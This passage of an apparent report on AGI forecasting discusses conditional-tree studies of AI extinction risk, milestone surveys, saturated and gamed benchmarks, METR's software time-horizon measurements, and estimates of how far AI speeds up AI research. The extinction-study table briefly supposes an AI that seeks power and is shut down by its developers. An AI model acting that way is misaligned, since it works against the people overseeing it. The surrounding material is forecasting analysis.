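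Very rare signals are also worth little, even when they are strong evidence. Suppose a signal has a 5% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 0.1% chance if it is far off. Seeing it would favour near AGI by 50 to 1, but watching for it adds only 0.1 to the expected value because it will probably never appear.

If the funder has to choose before the signal could appear, the expected value stays at 5, however reliable the signal is. Waiting for the signal makes sense only if the delay reduces each programme's value by less than about 12%. The funder could also start the slow programme and switch if the signal appears. If a late switch yielded 3 units instead of 4, the expected value would rise to 5.15, so a late signal can still be worth a little when people can revise the decision.

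### Conditional trees

AGI has never arrived, so there is no data on how often a signal appears before it, and the probabilities have to come from judgment. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way of using experts' judgment to find informative questions. The study was about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, not about when AGI would arrive.

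The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best event, added detail and said what their estimate would be if it happened. Most interviews repeated this for two later dates, which produced a chain of increasingly strong warnings. Each interviewee could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became a top question.

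Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the experts' views stood in for the experts. The researchers mainly used these quick answers to choose a small set of questions for a longer survey of the eight superforecasters and 11 experts. Each expert answered only a few of the questions.

To score a question, the researchers asked for the chance that the event would happen and for the chance of extinction if it did. They measured each change in belief, from a probability *p* to a new probability *q*, with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

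*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The question's value of information is the average change over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. The researchers divided this by the highest value possible for that forecaster. The result is the share of uncertainty about extinction that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

| Question | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
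|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
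| AI investment is high, but alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (a popular Metaculus question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular ones from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. For example, one superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut large numbers of people out of services such as banking and voting, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The question scored 25% for that person and averaged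 about 0.5% for the other seven. The quick screening also predicted the experts' answers badly. A question about AI buying goods and services by itself, picked at random from its bottom half, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

Many of the highest-scoring events would come too late to be useful warnings. A million accidental deaths would be strong evidence that AI was dangerous, but people would want to act before then. No one can answer the experts' top two questions until 2070. Deep learning revenue is easier to track and available earlier, but the experts expected to learn little from it.

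A high score also doesn't mean a question's answer would change a decision. On the same scale, the funder's useful signal would remove 19% of the uncertainty about whether AGI is near. The weaker signal would remove 3.5%, about the same share as the superforecasters' top question for 2030, yet it is worth nothing to the funder. The method finds questions whose answers would change people's minds, but someone still has to work out what those people would do differently.

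### LEAP's questions about AI research

The fourth wave of LEAP, the standing panel of experts and superforecasters, covered milestones that might show AI speeding up its own development. These milestones matter because, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains, some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

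The table gives the median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025.

| Question | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience (7% at the time) | Close to 7% through 2040 |
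| Value of top AI companies per employee ($14.2 million at the time) | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Three companies with five or fewer full-time employees, each worth at least $10 billion | 50% chance by the end of 2032 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres (36 gigawatts in 2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the coding benchmark, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. When the benchmark first appeared, the best model had solved none of its hard problems.

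The score was also noisy. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The benchmark's organisers keep replacing the problems, which makes it harder for companies to train on them but leaves fewer for each test. Under the panel's rules, later sets could not lower the result, so one lucky run could have settled the question.

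Several of the other milestones could occur without faster AI research. Some panelists saw high valuations and rapid data-centre construction as signs of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. Under either view, companies would have high values per employee, at least for a while. Junior hiring could stay low because of the wider economy, and a company could keep its official headcount at five by using contractors. Data-centre capacity is easier to verify, but it doesn't measure what AI can do with it.

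A forecast of when a milestone will happen also doesn't show how much the milestone should change an AGI forecast. To learn that, the panel would need to give AGI dates both for if the milestone happens on time and for if it doesn't.

### Signs of a fast path and a slow path

One list of indicators from the start of 2025 came from comparing the slowest and fastest plausible paths to AGI, defined as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, AI is as common as smartphones by 2035 but hasn't overturned the way society works. On the fast path, AGI could arrive soon after 2028. According to the list, if AI was on the fast path, there should be major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

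Sarma and colleagues organised their indicators for RAND around questions on which forecasters disagree, including whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, whether AI will speed up its own development, and how quickly it will spread through the economy. The table compares the two lists with evidence from 2026.

| Subject | 2025 list: sign of a fast path | RAND's indicator | Evidence from 2026 |
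|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Gains in mathematics and coding carry over to work without clear right answers | Scores on tests of new kinds of problem | Best score on FrontierMath reached 94%; evidence on less clear-cut work is weaker |
| Long tasks | Agents work reliably for hours, then longer | Completing software projects of several weeks (an example elsewhere in the report) | 80% success on three-hour software tasks in May, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports |
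| AI research | AI speeds up its own development, though outsiders may not see it | Share of AI research tasks that AI automates | AI Futures Project estimated that overall AI progress was 1.7 times its historical rate |
| Investment | Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Cost of training runs, and whether more computing still helps | Computing capacity doubled about every seven months |
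| Economic use | AI spreads beyond early adopters | Productivity and depth of adoption | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue |
| Breakthroughs | At least one new technique a year as important as reasoning models | None | No agreed rule for what counts |
| Security | AI resists attempts to trick it | Ability to carry out cyber, biological and other sensitive tasks | No single measure covers both |

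The investment sign has clearly appeared. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year. Agents that work for several hours have also appeared, at least in software. Revenue suggests that many businesses now find AI useful, though it doesn't show that AI can adapt to a new workplace as easily as a new employee can.

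The reasoning result is harder to interpret because the slow path also included increasingly impressive scores on FrontierMath. On that path, AI would keep improving at self-contained problems with clear answers but make little progress on other work, so even a near-perfect score doesn't separate the two paths very well. AI's solutions to famous open problems are stronger evidence for the fast path, since on the slow path AI would struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours. That evidence is still limited, because a mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and AI would do best at that kind of work on both paths.

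Even on the slow path, AI doubled the speed of the people looking for the next breakthrough, so a moderate speed-up wouldn't distinguish the paths either. The indicators that would distinguish them best, such as AI's ability to learn continuously on the job, are among the hardest to quantify.

RAND's indicators cover dangerous abilities directly, which matters to a government deciding how to protect its computer networks. But most have no level or date attached, so two officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether anything important had changed. Sarma and colleagues intend them for continuing assessment, not as automatic triggers. They do give two examples of results that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second needs a definition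 of "half", since AI could do half the tasks while people still spent most of their time on the important ones.

The assessment also needs frequent updating. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath as a test on which AI was still well below expert level, but AI had nearly reached the maximum score by September.

People watching the same indicators can change their minds in one direction and then the other within months. 80,000 Hours describes how many people expected AGI sooner after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, became more sceptical in the second half of 2025, and shifted back in early 2026. In its view, AI became a little more useful every month throughout this period. Forecasters could guard against such swings by writing down in advance how likely they think each result is under each scenario.

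### Saturated and gamed benchmarks

Benchmarks stop being informative when most models score near the maximum. When MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. The original LiveCodeBench, an older coding test than the one in the LEAP survey, has the same problem. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the top two models scored 91.7% and 90.8%. That gap is weak evidence of which model is better at programming, and a much more capable model could gain at most about eight points.

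Public tests also become targets, and a measure stops being a good measure once people try to maximise it (Goodhart's law). A company may train a model to do well on a particular style of question, or the questions may enter the training data by accident. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions. GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen some of the questions before.

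Companies can also influence how their models are tested. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but the version it released was substantially different. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. This is a reason to look for other evidence of mathematical ability, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Unsolved problems can provide that evidence because nobody can train a model on an answer that hasn't been found.

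Sarma and colleagues recommend private tests, new questions added regularly, and evaluators independent of AI companies. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Using several kinds of test reduces the risk that one leaked set of questions will mislead everyone.

All-or-nothing tests can also give too little warning. Suppose a task has ten steps, and AI must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% and then to 60%. Tracking the individual steps would give earlier warning than waiting for the whole-task rate to pass 50%, which would look like a sudden breakthrough.

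### Chess and the bar exam

For decades, people treated chess as a test of machine intelligence because it seemed to require reasoning and anyone could see who had won. Skill at chess also seemed to be a sign of wider ability, since a person who plays well can also hold a conversation and plan a journey. But programs came to play superbly by searching through huge numbers of moves, without being able to reason about anything else.

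After training on a vast amount of text, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. But it lacked much of what a lawyer needs. It had no lasting memory of a client, lost track during long chains of reasoning and sometimes made up facts. Passing the exam therefore didn't mean that AI was about to replace lawyers.

Unlike a chess program, GPT-4 could also write software and answer medical questions, so its exam results were some evidence of general ability. Later models can work on software for hours, which requires some of the sustained reasoning that GPT-4 lacked. The exam results were therefore a reason to expect more progress, but they did not show how long the missing abilities would take to develop. They were also not tied to a decision. Sarma and colleagues note that AI passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no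 single result dramatically changed policy.

"The first AI to do X" is an especially weak kind of milestone because a stunt can meet it. In 1984, a program called Racter produced a book of stories and aphorisms that interested people mainly because a computer had written it. Similarly, an AI could make its first accepted contribution to a software project by correcting a spelling mistake.

Real work is usually a better test of AI than an exam. Researchers could ask AI to fix a random sample of reported bugs in public software projects and count how many fixes the projects' maintainers accept. The percentage accepted would measure useful work and could show progress before it reached 100%. People have been too optimistic about AI's progress on real-world tasks such as driving and too pessimistic about its progress on many artificial tests, which suggests that the two kinds of milestone measure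 different things.

Even this test would become misleading as AI improved. Suppose AI can fix 60 out of 100 faults. Once the projects use it to fix those 60, only the 40 it can't fix remain, and it would score zero on a new sample of them. Researchers could keep testing AI on the original 100, but the solutions would eventually end up in its training data.

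## The length of software task an AI can finish

METR compares AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of software task they can finish, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so researchers can put models from 2019 and 2026 on the same chart.

METR's chart is among the most widely shared pieces of evidence about AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer calling it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. People who post it often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which is far more than the chart can show.

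### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. The original set had 170.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if there are no usable times.
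3. AI agents (models with tools that let them run code and take other actions) attempt each task about eight times.
4. For each agent, the researchers fit a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of task length.
5. They read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
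| Look up simple facts on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The fitted curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a *β* of 0.86, that comes to 2 hours. The same curve predicts 88% success on one-hour tasks and 23% on 40-hour tasks.

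A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Part of the improvement came from handling mistakes better. In 12 of its 31 failed attempts, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, though it gave up too early in 16.

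### How fast the horizon doubles

In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

METR revised its task set in January 2026. The new set, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old set. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with both sets, but recent growth looked faster with the new one.

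| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show growth speeding up, but they differ mostly because they use different tasks. The new task set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the line between the two models steeper.

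The growth rate can be very different on other tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easiest problems, which would exaggerate the growth.

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can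 finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### From three hours to a working year

In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to grow about 667-fold, or double about 9.4 times, to reach it. The date depends on how long each doubling takes.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

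| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date reached, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 measurements | 34 months | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo | 38 months | Mid-2029 |
| 4.5 months | Lifland | 42 months | Late 2029 |
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 66 months | Late 2031 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays the result by 9.4 months. The next table shows how much the other assumptions matter.

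| Change to the calculation | Effect at 4 months per doubling | Effect at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The true starting horizon is half as long | 4 months later | 7 months later |
| The target is three working years | 6 months later | 11 months later |
| 50% success is enough, and that horizon is five times as long | 9 months earlier | 16 months earlier |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 12 months earlier | 22 months earlier |
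| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before | 20 months later | 36 months later |

The biggest uncertainty is therefore whether the pace will hold. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models specifically to act as agents and eventually using AI to do AI research would speed the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. Lifland and colleagues report that people strongly disagree about how much the doubling time will shrink as models improve, which leads to vastly different predictions.

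Kwa and colleagues' forecast depends heavily on which trend they extrapolate. Using all the data since 2019, they estimated that AI would reach 50% success on month-long tasks (167 working hours) in about mid-2029. Using only the 2024–2025 trend moved the date to around 2027. If AI can now finish 40-hour tasks half the time, it needs two more doublings to reach month-long tasks, which would take until the middle of 2027 at the most recent rate.

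### Uncertainty in the measurements

The most-discussed measurement of early 2026 was for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the test set had few very long tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

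A few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR (2026) excluded tasks that are publicly available online, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than the previous model. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimates. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. In the real data, occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 80% too early and 50% too late.

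Measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR has likely overestimated length most for the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

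Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not add the same difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's curve treats both tenfold increases as equal steps in difficulty.

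The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks tends to shift all the models' horizons in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at four months per doubling this would shift the forecast date for AI finishing year-long tasks by only five months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR's best engineers attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be too slow.

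### Clean tasks and messy work

Most jobs require people to work with others, use knowledge that nobody has written down and decide what counts as a good result. METR's tasks leave most of this out. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

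Familiarity with a project also affects how long a task takes. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

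Naam converted these models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into time horizons instead of using METR measurements, which adds another source of error. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If OpenAI measured task length by how long its own staff would take, the gap between contractors and maintainers could account for much of the 33-fold difference. Even with these caveats, METR's figure would not be a good guide to how AI performs in an ordinary workplace.

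The November update included some work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits evidence from Epoch AI that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Someone who applies the software doubling time to management or law assumes that this training will work equally well there.

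### Reliability

An AI that fails half the time is useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, as when a programmer can run a test and try again. It is much less useful for changing a bank's payment system. Trying again may not help. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

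Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a simple model to METR's results. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, so its success rate has a half-life. The model gives a rough estimate of horizons at higher reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon was much shorter than the model implies, so its 99% horizon could be too.

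### No agreed horizon for replacing an engineer

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because new employees often start to be productive after about that long. Kokotajlo has set much longer thresholds for Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He used to think that AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to reach it, but in April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

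One reason for the disagreement is that an engineer's year isn't a single 2,000-hour task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could easily divide them up. Much of an engineer's year is also short tasks, which AI may be able to do long before it has a one-year horizon. But an engineer also remembers why the team made a decision in March and notices in October that it no longer makes sense. A test of self-contained tasks can't show whether AI would do the same.

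### Trials with experienced developers

Time horizons measure AI working alone. METR has also run trials to measure uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In the first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

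The developers could easily misjudge the effect because they did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI. Time spent waiting for AI or correcting its work may also have felt shorter than time spent writing code. METR could estimate the effect because it randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI and compared the two groups.

The slowdown is less surprising given how well the maintainers knew their projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. If maintainers work 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, that hour would be only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

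A follow-up in February 2026 found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Two months later, Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey that AI made them about four times as fast.

The survey covered different people using newer models, so it doesn't directly contradict the trial. But Lifland and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the speed-up, and Kokotajlo estimated that the true speed-up for coding at AI companies was about 2x. Staff may also count work they would never have done without AI. Someone who uses AI to build three extra prototypes in a day may feel four times as productive, even if only one of the four was worth building.

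### Decisions the measure can inform

Time horizons are most useful to people who test AI or write rules for it. The horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, and a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven. At the faster rate, a testing institute whose longest task takes 40 hours would need tasks of about 320 hours a year later. Timing three people on one of those tasks would take almost 1,000 hours of skilled work, so the institute should start early or find another way to judge difficulty. A government that reviews its AI rules every two years could face a 64-fold increase in the horizon between reviews.

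A company can use the 80% horizon to choose which work to try giving to AI first, but it should then test AI on its own projects and count the time staff spend checking the results. The time horizon is a poor basis for cutting engineering jobs or advising a student not to learn programming, since nobody knows what task length corresponds to an engineer's or a programmer's job.

The key date for the funder choosing between a slow and a quick safety programme was December 2030. AI would reach year-long software tasks in mid-2029 if the length of task it can finish doubles every four months, and in late 2031 if it doubles every seven. These dates fall on either side of December 2030, so the doubling time could affect the choice. But the funder would also need to estimate how long after that milestone AGI would arrive, or whether it might arrive first, and METR's chart has no data on either.

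## How far AI automates and speeds up AI research

METR's time horizons come from test tasks. Evidence about real AI research comes mostly from inside the companies that do it, and it concerns four quantities that people often confuse:

1. The share of a company's code that AI writes.
2. The share of research tasks that AI completes without help.
3. Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to the company's staff.
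4. AI-driven acceleration, which is how many times faster overall AI progress runs because AI helps to produce it.

AI-driven acceleration matters most for forecasting AGI because it changes how soon every later advance arrives. It is also the hardest of the four to measure. A company can count AI-written code automatically, but the count is a poor measure of the pace of progress.

### Eight times the code

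Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, as Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In August the company still didn't think its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026).

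Thomas Kwa of METR showed how these figures can fit together. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output follows a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or 2.83, which is the uplift. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and that doesn't grow when staff work faster. Kwa uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

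The true figures could be lower. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's early trial with open-source developers, people wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra code would bring Anthropic's uplift down to about 2. Staff also use AI to write code that is barely useful, and Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The true figures could also be higher, because the calculation assumes AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would be 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

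AI could also speed up progress a great deal while writing hardly any code, by suggesting one much better training method. And new techniques can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to find them. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

### Asking staff how much faster they are

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a demanding definition of uplift. A company has an uplift of 4 if it would be just as happy to give up AI and instead have technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, but Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company had reached an uplift of 4 by this definition.

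People answering surveys usually have something less precise in mind. METR (2026) separates "speed" uplift, the difference in how long tasks take, from "value" uplift, the difference in how much useful work gets done. Extra tasks of little value raise speed uplift more than value uplift. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

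Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they are becoming impractical. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer AI, it couldn't reliably measure the time some developers spent on each task because they were running several agents at once. So nobody outside the companies has a good direct measurement of uplift. The alternative is to measure how fast the models are improving and infer uplift from that.

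### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had an unusual chance to do this in 2026. Anthropic invited it to review internal data and interview staff, and METR took no payment (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use.

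METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
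| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.9 could still be right. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

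All of these figures include some extra speed that AI did not cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI-driven acceleration is about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The AI Futures Project also estimated 1.7, but it published five days after METR, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress that began in late 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI mattered more at that point. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

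Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

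### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a speedup of about tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The first concerns training compute. AI improves because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that use it better. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four while training compute still contributes one would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration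 and how much of it comes from AI.

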